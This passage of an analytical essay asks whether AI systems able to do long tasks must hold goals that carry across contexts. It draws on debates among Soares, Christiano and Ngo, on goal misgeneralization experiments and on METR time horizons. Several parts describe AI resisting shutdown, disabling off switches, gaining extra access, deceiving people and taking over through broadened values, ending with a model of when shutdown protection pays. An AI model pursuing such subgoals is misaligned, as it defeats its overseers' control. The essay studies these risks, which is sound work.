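Christiano added that if a prompt determines what a system wants, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to do this, or to test whether they have succeeded. He thought much of the persuasiveness of Soares's argument came from an ambiguity in the word "want". By definition, any system that completes a long task "wants" to complete it, but it doesn't follow that the system will undermine tests and safety measures. A commenter who defended Soares replied that the post's title is only about wanting, not about hidden or uncontrollable wanting. On this view, the first step is to show that the ability to complete long tasks comes with wants, and whether people can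 see and control those wants is a separate question. This reply successfully defends the title, but it doesn't support the conclusion that a system's objective generalizes along with its skill.

Ngo had put a related case to Yudkowsky in 2021. He imagined a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan, but is only ever given hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that training would reliably produce one that cared only about hypothetical situations. He then considered what would happen if the same planner, unchanged, were given the actual world as its next hypothetical situation. Its plans would then be very dangerous, he argued, even though it had acquired no new desire. He concluded that the danger lay in "the structure of planning" and not in any internal property of caring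 about reality.

The exercise gives good reason to be wary of powerful planners, but it doesn't support the claim that objectives generalize across contexts. The planner keeps no objective from one problem to the next, so if several of its plans included a harmful attempt to seize computing time, the same subgoal would recur without any cross-context goal.

Soares had another reason to doubt that users could keep the objective outside the system. In an earlier comment, quoted by a reader below the post, he argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a hard project in advance. Suppose a research project involves 20 consecutive experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would have to cover 3^20 sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion, and many of them would require instructions for rethinking the whole subject. A reasoner that responds to the results as they arrive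 is a much shorter way to express the same plan. So an AI that only gives advice will either find no usable plan, recommend running a reasoner in real time, or ask for each new observation and return the next action. Soares concluded that its developers would then have to align the reasoner or the adviser itself.

Other commenters replied that the user can ask for a good next action each time something happens. One described an AI that works toward an objective for six months while people review an hour of its actions at a time and rate how promising they look. Such an AI might aim only to take actions that its reviewers would rate highly, or at some other stand-in for the six-month result, and never at the result itself. The commenter thought this made danger less likely, and it does mean that long tasks need not require long-range goals. But if the AI wanted good ratings for their own sake,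 it could want them on every project, and the method would have replaced a six-month goal with one that generalizes across contexts.

### Returning to the target after each surprise

Soares describes a system that can do long tasks as a "robust generalist wrench-remover", where a wrench is anything that disrupts its plans. Persistence matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a job involves 100 obstacles, each equally likely to end it. To finish half of such jobs, a system must get past each obstacle about 99.3% of the time. With only 10 obstacles, 93.3% is enough. A system that switched to a new target after one obstacle in twenty would finish about 0.6% of the jobs with 100 obstacles.

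Ngo had suggested to Yudkowsky that powerful reasoning might come without this persistence. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the data, but after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because training had never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky thought that limiting how far back a system can attend was an obvious precaution but not enough to make it safe, because information about earlier events might leak through what the system could still access. He also recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on passages of about 4,000. He would not have been surprised if it had worked on passages ten times longer still.

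Ngo's agent shows that general reasoning can exist without lasting pursuit of a target. However, it can't do long tasks, as Soares would expect, so it isn't a counterexample to his argument.

Soares's picture is more worrying when the obstacle is a person. He writes that if people protest and try to shut the system down, they become "just another wrench". A commenter pointed out that a system that completes a task with probability p has to cope with the obstacles that would defeat a weaker system, except those whose probability is at most 1 − p. If users cancel one trip in a hundred, a travel assistant can stop whenever they do and still have a very high success rate. It can find a night train when the airline cancels the flight without looking for a way around a traveller who cancels the trip.

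A model can also take part in a long job without keeping track of the target itself. Developers often surround a language model with a scaffold, software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and gives it the next step. Some commenters thought that the model and scaffold together can want something that the model alone does not. The whole system moves steadily toward a target despite obstacles, even though the model within it only answers a series of questions. A defender of Soares said, correctly by the behaviorist definition, that language models with suitable prompts and scaffolds already want things, though less strongly than humans do.

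Critics accepted that the combined system can reach long-range goals, but pointed out that people write the prompt and the scaffold and can understand how both work. One critic compared the model to an employee who does each day's work as a manager directs and has no interest in where the company will be in ten years. Someone objected that managers create strong incentives, which give employees wants of their own. The critic agreed, but replied that those wants may be short-range, and that the danger depends a good deal on how far into the future they extend. The employee is a fair model of a context-bound goal inside a larger system, but having such goals inside it doesn't make the larger system safe, because the company may still do harm that no individual employee intended.

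### What training produces

The argument now depends almost entirely on premise 5, that training for this skill produces a general pursuer of targets. Ngo asked Yudkowsky why training should produce strong general agents more often than other systems that score equally well. Yudkowsky replied that some hard problems consist of many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and fit together. He argued that many search methods will find such patterns before they find a separate solution to each subproblem. His claim was about what training finds first, and he did not say that other kinds of system are impossible.

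*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page on the book's companion site, gives OpenAI's model o1 as an example. OpenAI tested o1 on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a system has to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. In one exercise, the target computer had failed to start, and o1 found a way to start it and get the text. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve generic puzzles rather than to hack. They conclude that "driven" behaviour comes automatically with such training.

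*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* argues that the world is so complicated that even a model that learns only to predict text would need internal parts to steer its attention toward whatever is most relevant if it were to predict well. It also describes a model that changes the punchline of a joke to avoid a swear word, because its earlier training had taught it not to swear.

Both examples show that persistence can carry over to tasks that training did not specifically cover. In o1's case, though, the exercise had set the text as the target. Nothing in the incident suggests that o1 had an objective it would also have pursued in an unrelated task, such as helping someone plan a meal. The incident is good evidence that skills transfer. It is also some evidence that useful subgoals appear without specific training, since o1 gained extra access along the way.

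In 2021 the participants were arguing about GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 and which was much weaker than current models. Ngo took it as some evidence that a system could do a range of reasoning tasks while "not being very agentic". Yudkowsky thought that it relied on an enormous number of memorized shallow patterns, and suspected that making such models larger would not by itself produce general intelligence. Both remarks are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained language models to complete tasks as well as to predict text.

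Ngo had another reason to doubt premise 5. He thought that people seek power largely because of how they evolved, and that emotions and reward signals drive their pursuit of goals. Human brains, by contrast, went through very little selection for science. He therefore expected an AI equal to Einstein at science to be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought people would overestimate the gap until they knew what the two abilities have in common.

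Christiano objected to Soares's claim and offered another explanation of where general wants come from. He thought a system that gets high reward across a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanied it during training. He called this much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim. He expected the tendency to grow as models become more competent, but not because of long tasks in particular.

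A desire of this kind would be a cross-context goal, so Christiano, one of the argument's sharpest critics, may offer a better case for its conclusion. But his case depends on how developers train AI systems. If they reward one system for bookings, repairs and everything else, reward is the one thing those tasks share. Christiano would have less reason to expect the same goal in a system that became equally skilled in some other way.

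Soares also argues in his post that a system has to pursue some target to do well on long tasks, but that this need not be the target its developers trained it on or asked for. His example is human evolution. People came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them, and in ancestral conditions these wants led to many surviving descendants. The invention of birth control later showed that people had been after these things all along, though an observer might earlier have thought they were trying to maximize their descendants. Soares expects an AI's real target to be a similar "tangled web of correlates" of the intended one.

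A commenter doubted that a careful observer would have made this mistake. The Kahun Papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE, contains recipes for contraceptives, and the commenter suspected that people had tried to have sex without pregnancy ever since they learned that one leads to the other. If so, the difference between what people wanted and what evolution had selected for was visible long before modern birth control. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to detect a similar mismatch in an AI.

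The second claim makes it harder to argue that "the objective" carries over with the skill. People can see the objective they assigned, but Soares thinks this is unlikely to be the system's exact goal. His example is also better evidence for several goals than for one. Hunger guides people most when they need food and much less after dinner, but people who have just eaten still buy food for the week ahead and weigh it against rent and friendship. Human motives fall somewhere between a separate goal for each task and a single final goal.

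The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who later reviewed the post, thought its point about the link between long tasks and wanting was right but not new. He observed that people who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't seem to pursue long-range goals on their own, while people who want an AI to found and run companies see this as a problem to fix. If they fixed it, the people who worry about AI would lose that reason for relief.

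Byrnes nevertheless gave three ways in which things could still go well:

- An AI could want a long-range outcome and also want to act with integrity and be helpful. If the second want is strong enough, it wins when the two conflict.
- Developers could build the want for a long-range outcome so that turning on them does not seem good to the AI in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes was sceptical about the practicalities of one proposal for doing this, but thought the idea sound in principle.
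- People could choose not to build AIs that pursue long-range goals by themselves, despite the economic pressure to do so, and keep humans in the loop.

Only the proposal to limit how a want generalizes conflicts with the claim that an objective must generalize along with the skill. The proposal to add integrity requires at least one objective to generalize, because integrity would offer little protection if it guided an AI in only some contexts. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still decide not to build such AIs.

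### Longer tasks since 2023

Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI systems could not do until they wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing similar posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster. Another commenter predicted that AIs would do tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness".

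The same commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AIs could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The commenter was 85% confident that, if AIs could do this, ones about as tool-like as GPT-4 could, which makes the chance of both about 60%. Somebody replied that people disagreed about the "tool-like" part, and that the commenter hadn't said how to measure it. So if AIs wrote such novels, that would confirm the forecast about their ability but wouldn't settle the one about their goals.

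METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since measured how quickly models have improved at long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

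Soares can fairly claim that wanting, in his behaviorist sense, has grown along with the length of the tasks models can complete. A sixteen-hour task is two working days, and something is likely to go wrong in that time. A model that finishes such tasks half the time must often notice the problem and get back on course. The apparent lack of wants in the language models of 2023 was therefore a poor guide to how later models would behave.

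His critics can claim that models have made this progress on tasks that somebody else chose. METR sets the target and scores whether the model reaches it, so each success shows skill at an assigned goal. If long tasks require a single goal that guides a system in every context, either these models already have such a goal or the requirement begins only at still longer tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to harder problems, and they name curing aging as one that seems to call for a dogged and strategic AI. But that reply again raises Ngo's question of where the threshold is, and it becomes less convincing each time models pass another likely threshold.

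METR's results don't confirm the critics' view either, since a model with a lasting goal of its own could have the same time horizon as a model without one.

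## How reasoning skill and motivation can be separated

If Soares's critics are right that models can do long tasks without lasting goals of their own, general reasoning must be able to work alongside motives that change with the situation. Engineers already build systems that take their goals from outside. Shard theory describes another possibility, a system with its own values, each active only in some situations.

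### Goals that come with the request

In a goal-conditioned policy such as a satellite navigation unit, skill and goal are separate. If the driver clears the address, the unit keeps its maps and route-finding program but has no destination.

Reasoning skill and motivation are harder to separate in planners that generate their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes how well an agent reaches targets from whether the targets are valid, and describes a component that can reject bad ones. But judging a target takes skill, because the agent has to work out whether and how it could reach it. An agent that became a better planner might therefore also choose different targets.

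A language model can get its goal from the prompt, the text it responds to. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. If the travel and software assistant is a language model, it has the same weights on Monday and Tuesday, but Monday's prompt describes a trip to Vienna and Tuesday's describes a program that crashes. If the operator starts a new conversation on Tuesday, the assistant has no record of the Vienna trip to act on.

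However, a prompt like "Book a trip to Vienna" is useful only if the model has learned to follow instructions. The tendency to follow them is in the weights, so it is present in every conversation. It still isn't a cross-context goal, because it gives the assistant no reason on Monday to prepare for Tuesday.

### Shard theory

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people could acquire their values mostly through a simple learning process, without genes that specify each value in detail. They thought the explanation might also apply to AI.

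A shard is a part of an agent's decision-making that becomes active in certain situations and favours certain outcomes. Suppose a toddler gets a sip from a juice pouch and enjoys it. Learning strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before, so the toddler is more likely to grab the next pouch. At first this juice shard is little more than a reflex. Once the child can predict the results of actions, the same shard can favour a whole plan, such as walking to the kitchen and opening the fridge. If several shards are active at once, each makes the agent more or less likely to choose a given plan. A wish to please a parent might outweigh the wish for juice.

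All the shards use the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so reasoning is general while motivation depends on the situation. A child who can work out how to reach the fridge can also work out how to reach a friend's house, but the juice shard doesn't influence the trip to the friend's house unless there is juice there.

Rewarding the assistant for good bookings would strengthen a tendency to favour plans that get travellers where they want to go, and rewarding it for repairing programs would strengthen a tendency to favour plans that make them run. Christiano expected a system trained on many kinds of task to have reward itself as a goal, because reward is what the tasks have in common. Shard theorists reply that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that these needn't include any thought of reward.

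Shard theory is hard to test. Early readers asked for a more precise definition, including how many neurons make up a shard and whether training can move neurons from one shard to another. The theory may also apply better to simple systems than to advanced ones. A commenter quoted in *shard theory is it true for humans* accepts it for very basic reinforcement learners but asks whether larger systems that run for longer might develop higher-level goals.

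### What moves the assistant on Wednesday

Suppose the company that runs the assistant goes bankrupt on Tuesday night and nobody switches the assistant off. On Wednesday it still has access to its accounts and a month of computing time that the company has already paid for. No user has sent a request, and nothing in its training resembled this. A defender of context-bound goals has to explain what, if anything, moves it now. There are four possible answers:

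- **Nothing does.** The assistant waits, or produces aimless output, until somebody gives it a job.
- **The nearest familiar situation does.** Unpaid bills have started to cause error messages, which look like Tuesday's crash, so the assistant tries to repair them.
- **The instruction does.** The assistant looks for an instruction that is still in force and follows it, or waits for a new one.
- **A broader goal takes over.** The assistant has an aim that covers both trips and programs, such as gaining resources, and spends the month pursuing it.

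Of the possible answers, only a broader goal would support the claim that the assistant has a goal that carries across contexts. Under the others, its skill is general but its motives are local, though some of them are still unsafe. For example, an assistant that mistakes a bankruptcy for a bug might pay the bills with a customer's credit card.

### CoinRun

Researchers have tested what happens to trained goals in new situations, mostly with small game-playing agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers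 then moved the coin to random places.

The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had carried both their skill and the wrong goal over to the new levels. Going right and getting the coin had always coincided in training, so the agents could not learn from the rewards which of the two mattered. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

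They also gave a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from no goal. It tests whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a "device" that followed a fixed rule from observations to actions. In a small grid world, the method assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent with a goal, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

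In another test, the researchers let the CoinRun character walk through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and whether a coin was present made no noticeable difference. The part that chose actions and the part that evaluated situations had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even this simple system had no single goal.

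In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the researchers had to know which two goals to separate.

Agents trained in a game with keys and chests made a different kind of error. They got a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of the keys were now useless. They had learned to collect keys as a subgoal, and they kept doing it when extra keys no longer helped them open chests.

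These agents were much weaker than current AI systems, and each had trained on only one game. The new levels were still CoinRun levels, so the result shows that a learned goal can extend beyond the exact situations used in training. It doesn't show that the goal would extend to every kind of situation, such as a conversation, where "go right" wouldn't give the agent anything to do.

### Later experiments

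In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and varied where the coin could appear in training. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to pursue coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with coins on the right also came to pursue the coin after it continued to learn in the test levels without any information about reward.

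A low score in a new level might mean only that an agent is bad at that level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this by measuring how well agents did at the substitute goal, which the researchers never used in training. The agents were still skilled enough to pursue it, so incompetence was not the main reason for their low scores.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how agents choose when their original goal may be absent. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some in a colour and shapes that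 no agent had seen in training, and ran each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs.

The training didn't require the agents to have consistent preferences among these objects, but they mostly did. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects so that the agent should usually choose the one with the higher score. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

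This counts against the view that nothing motivates an agent outside its training, at least when the situation is only moderately new. It fits better with the view that the agent acts on resemblance to its training. Agents preferred objects that shared conspicuous features with their training goals, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze game, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it can be hard to predict which familiar situation an agent will treat as most similar to a new one. On Wednesday, the assistant might treat the error messages as a repair job or the unanswered emails as a travel job, depending on features its designers never thought about.

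The order of training also mattered. Agents that learned a second goal often kept some attraction to features of the first, and when the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from the training history using a model with few parameters. This offers some hope of forecasting how goals will generalize, although an 8-by-8 maze is far simpler than the settings in which AI assistants work.

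Several separate attractions to shapes and colours would give an agent the same consistent ranking of objects as a single goal, if their strengths added up. So a consistent ranking doesn't show that one goal is behind all of the agent's choices.

### The Minecraft case

In a chatroom conversation, the blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky about a much richer game, Minecraft. He asked him to imagine an AI that gets rewards for accomplishments such as finding diamonds and killing dragons. Alexander wanted to know whether it would become a "laser-like" planner that focuses on the next accomplishment, or develop separate drives for useful things such as food, tools and experience points, as people did through evolution.

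Yudkowsky said the answer depended on whether the AI was specialized for Minecraft or had general intelligence. He imagined the specialized system as a relative of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with one network to evaluate situations, another to suggest actions, and a search through possible futures. Its developers would reward each accomplishment only once so that it learned to do many different things. He expected its plans to match the rewarded accomplishments quite well. An observer with superhuman insight would see strange blind spots in the system, and an opponent could probably find situations it misjudged. But if later situations were just like those in training, mistakes that mattered would show up during training, and further training would remove them.

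He gave a similar answer for a general system, but with more conditions. Developers might be able to train one without disaster if they could practise safely in a world exactly like the one where it would work, if its outputs could not kill anyone during training, if the rewards captured everything they wanted, and if it did not exceed human-level general intelligence. He thought alignment was difficult because no known task that could save the world from other AI systems meets these conditions.

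Alexander asked whether Yudkowsky meant that even fairly weak AIs would be closer to the laser-like planner if they were trained amid obvious subgoals. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo-type systems are more consequentialist than people usually are, because search is such a large part of how they work. He thought GPT-2, an early language model, was far less consequentialist. He also called AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist", since it plans well but only about Go.

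Neither of Yudkowsky's answers settles what would happen on Wednesday. He explains how training could remove stray motives that affect play in Minecraft, but this works only while the AI stays in the world it trained in. Langosco and colleagues violated this condition just by moving a coin. If an agent had a motive that made no difference in Minecraft, training there would create no pressure to remove it, and nobody would discover it until the agent was somewhere else.

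### Following instructions in a new situation

Developers could try to avoid this problem by making the assistant depend on instructions in every context. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a version of this approach in an essay that criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely and, if possible, have no long-term goals except those their instructions imply. For safety, he would rely mostly on motives about actions, especially a firm tendency to reject options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. He thinks these motives can be somewhat strange and imperfect, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations an AI actually meets.

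Carlsmith acknowledges that AI models have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but he thinks most did so for recognizable goals, such as completing the task or being helpful, or for goals found in the prompt. Some might have been pursuing power or survival for its own sake. When he wrote, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change quickly.

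An assistant with no new instructions could wait, which would be harmless. But if a stranger emails it a request to transfer a company's remaining money, the email has the form of an instruction, so the assistant needs some way to decide whose instructions count. It may also have old instructions that nobody cancelled, such as a traveller's request to keep a trip on schedule, and it has to decide how far to go in carrying them out.

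The instructions alone can't settle these questions. The assistant needs a standing tendency to obey the right people and refuse certain actions, including in situations its developers did not foresee. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious difficulty. He worries that good motives may fail to generalize the first time it matters, that an AI may only pretend to have them, and that an AI with some long-term goal may find a harmful method that its prohibitions don't cover.

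His approach therefore needs some motives to generalize, but they don't have to be cross-context goals. A refusal to deceive people rules out certain actions without giving the assistant an outcome to work towards. The assistant could refuse to deceive people in every situation and still have no use for its month of computing time.

### Value systematization

Ngo had argued against Yudkowsky that reasoning and agency can be separate, but he later gave a reason to expect a broader goal to become dominant. *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for advanced AIs to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give them a reason to take over.

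Ngo compares the way an agent simplifies its values to scientific explanation. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Similarly, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, but many come to treat them as consequences of one value, maximizing welfare. The simpler value will sometimes conflict with the old ones. Ngo describes the process as a compromise between simplicity and "conservatism", his word for preserving the values and goals an agent already has.

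An assistant might begin with separate values such as curiosity, gaining access to tools and stockpiling resources. Ngo suggests that these could become a single value of gaining power over the world. But this systematization can also be benign. For example, obedience and human morality could combine into a value of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

He suggests several possible causes in AI. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that generalize, and developers encourage this because it improves skills and beliefs. The same pressure might simplify values. An AI might also reason explicitly about which broader value best fits its existing ones, and training might then make its conclusions permanent.

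Ngo also thinks a new situation could trigger the process. He compares it with a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. The assistant might likewise manage with separate values for trips and programs until it faced a month in which neither applied. What it did on Wednesday would then be hard to predict from its behaviour on Monday and Tuesday.

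This is also Ngo's reply to shard theory. He is sympathetic to it, but thinks bargaining between shards could leave some with almost no influence. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty is valuable only as a means, and start lying whenever it helps.

Critics of the essay asked why an agent would change its values in this way. One pointed out that if an agent cares about X, Y and Z, finding a simple principle W behind them gives it no reason to start caring about W. The agent might use W as a shortcut and check now and then that W still leads to X, Y and Z. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob and has great political power might pursue a plan as broad as improving the whole economy for their sake, while still caring only about the two of them.

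Ngo replied that the old values may not be clear enough to keep. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their environments. Darwin's theory changed what "fitness" meant, rather than just adding an explanation to that idea. Similarly, a person with rules against both lying and causing harm may have no definite answer about what to do when the rules conflict, or even about what counts as a lie. Ngo thinks that an agent that values simplicity and wants its preferences to be well defined in many situations will systematize its values to get such answers.

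Others asked why the agent couldn't act on whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people often do, or add an exception each time two values conflicted. One commenter compared this to chess, where players refine their rules and add exceptions as they gain experience. Someone else replied that a chess player's exceptions all serve one goal, winning. That is true of chess, but it isn't obvious that an assistant's values for trips and programs must also serve a common goal.

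The critics seem right that resolving a conflict requires only some way of choosing, which could be much less than a new final goal. Ngo's argument depends on how much an agent cares about simplicity, and he is cautious about this. He notes that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and he expects advanced AIs to need simplicity less than human brains do. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. For example, an AI that wants resources may end up wanting just money if money is the only resource available in its further training. He agrees that the whole idea is very speculative.

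### Testing the idea on people

People can plan in almost any domain, so their behavior is a useful test of whether a general reasoner must act consistently across situations. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home and in games. The average correlation between one test of honesty and another was only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A child who copied answers in class was only slightly more likely than others to take money.

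Walter Mischel (1968) reviewed research on many traits in *Personality and Assessment* and found that correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceeded about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation between people, so knowing how somebody acts in one situation helps little in predicting how they will act in another.

Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and other colleagues later studied children at a summer camp and recorded how each child behaved in particular situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Many children had stable if-then profiles. One might be aggressive when warned by an adult but not when teased by another child, while another child showed the reverse pattern. Profiles from different halves of the observations had an average correlation of nearly 0.5 for verbal aggression, though it was lower for some other behaviour.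 Shard theory would predict roughly this kind of consistent tendency that depends on the situation.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single action is a poor measure of personality, just as a single question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day. One day's record typically correlated with another's at below 0.3, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at 0.8 or more.

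A standard formula shows why averaging makes so much difference. If any two tests have a correlation of r, the expected correlation between the averages of two sets of k tests is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single honesty tests correlate at 0.23, as Hartshorne and May found, sets of ten should correlate at about 0.75 and sets of twenty at about 0.86. A child's average honesty can therefore be quite stable even though one test is a poor predictor of the next. William Fleeson found a similar pattern in 2001 when he asked people to describe their behaviour several times a day. Each person's behaviour varied a great deal from hour to hour, but their average was very stable.

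Epstein and Fleeson show that people have lasting general tendencies. However, a person can be more honest than average without having honesty as a goal in every situation, and their average behavior doesn't show which situations are the exceptions. Those exceptions matter most to anyone worried about what an AI will do in one unfamiliar and dangerous situation.

Studies of values are more relevant to this question than studies of traits. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) note that psychologists have generally regarded social values as abstract goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. In three experiments, Frost (2006) found that the situation influenced whether people used such values to make decisions. Rigoli proposes that the brain represents values in a hierarchy, and tries to explain how people come to hold ultimate values that apply across contexts. So people may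 well have broad values but act on them only some of the time.

Human beings are good evidence that general reasoning doesn't require uniform conduct, but weaker evidence that such reasoning can exist without a goal that applies across contexts. A boy who copies answers but never steals may care about marks and not about money. Or he may want his parents' approval in both cases and think he would lose it only by stealing. The correlation between copying and stealing would be the same either way.

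## Per-task goals and the subgoals they produce

A per-task goal begins and ends with its task. Even if the travel and software assistant has only per-task goals, it may seek extra access or try to avoid a shutdown while working on a task. How often this happens depends on how long its tasks are and what it is free to do to finish them.

### General capability as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* makes the fullest case for building general capability out of per-task goals. Drexler argues that a collection of services can be general because it can develop new ones. When a user needs something that no existing system can do, a development system builds one that can. For a trip to Vienna, one service might ask about the traveller's preferences, another search timetables, a third pay and a fourth check the result. Each job, including building or upgrading a service, has to end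 without undue cost or delay. Such a collection could in time do whatever a general agent could, although none of its parts would have a goal beyond its own job.

Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a superintelligent system can have a goal with limited scope and duration. Drexler's example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. A much better translator might use extensive knowledge of history and chemistry to translate one sentence. Gathering resources for next year would bring it "no net benefit", and developers could train it to avoid such waste. Drexler concludes that convergent subgoals arise from goals of indefinite scope and duration, and he thinks nearly all practical tasks are bounded or can be.

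Like Bostrom with his 32 paperclips, Drexler recognizes that a narrow goal may have no natural limit. He cites Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who remarked in about 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a use for every resource within reach. Drexler's own example is a system with internet access whose objective is to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. Tasks can be bounded, but customers won't necessarily ask for bounded ones, since many would like more money.

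Drexler expects something like convergent subgoals in the economy of services as a whole. Developers keep services that are useful and don't break themselves, firms compete to improve their technology, and successful services earn more resources. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. He warns against treating them as the will of a single agent, since an economy can accumulate resources without anyone planning the total.

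Drexler later reviewed his proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* and judged that it fits today's reality "quite well", though large language models (LLMs) were unlike anything he had anticipated. The proposal fits best if each session with a model counts as a service. But one model now does jobs that Drexler would have divided among many systems, and often the only difference between one job and the next is the prompt that gives the model its goal.

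### The coffee robot

A well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell seems to show a small task producing a convergent subgoal. In Scientific American's account, a robot told only to fetch coffee has a "strong incentive" to disable its off switch, or even to kill people who might interfere. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it needs no wish to survive to have this incentive, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off.

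*You can't get the coffee if you're dead* lists conditions for the argument. The argument applies by default, if nobody has taken other measures to prevent the behaviour, and it requires the robot to know enough about the world to see that no coffee will arrive if it stops working.

Fetching coffee is about as bounded as a practical task gets, so an end point alone doesn't remove the reason for self-preservation. But that reason lasts only until the robot delivers the coffee, and its strength depends on how likely someone is to press the off switch before then. If the risk is one in a million, disabling the switch may not be worth the effort. Drexler and Russell are both making claims about trade-offs, and a small model shows when each of them is right.

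### A model of interruption

Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. The task has n steps, and each step has a 1% chance of an interruption that ends the task. The agent can choose protection that removes this risk but lowers its payoff by 0.05.

Without protection, the agent finishes with probability 0.99^n. Protection raises this to 1, so it is worth buying when

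1 − 0.99^n > 0.05

| Steps in the task | Chance of interruption | Net gain from protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | −0.040 |
| 3 | 0.030 | −0.020 |
| 5 | 0.049 | −0.001 |
| 6 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.584 |

The agent secures protection for any task of six steps or more. In every row it has the same kind of goal, which ends with the task. Drexler is right about the translator at the top of the table, and Russell about a robot near the bottom. As AI systems take on work that would take a person hours or days, more of their tasks will presumably fall in the lower rows, even if their goals don't change.

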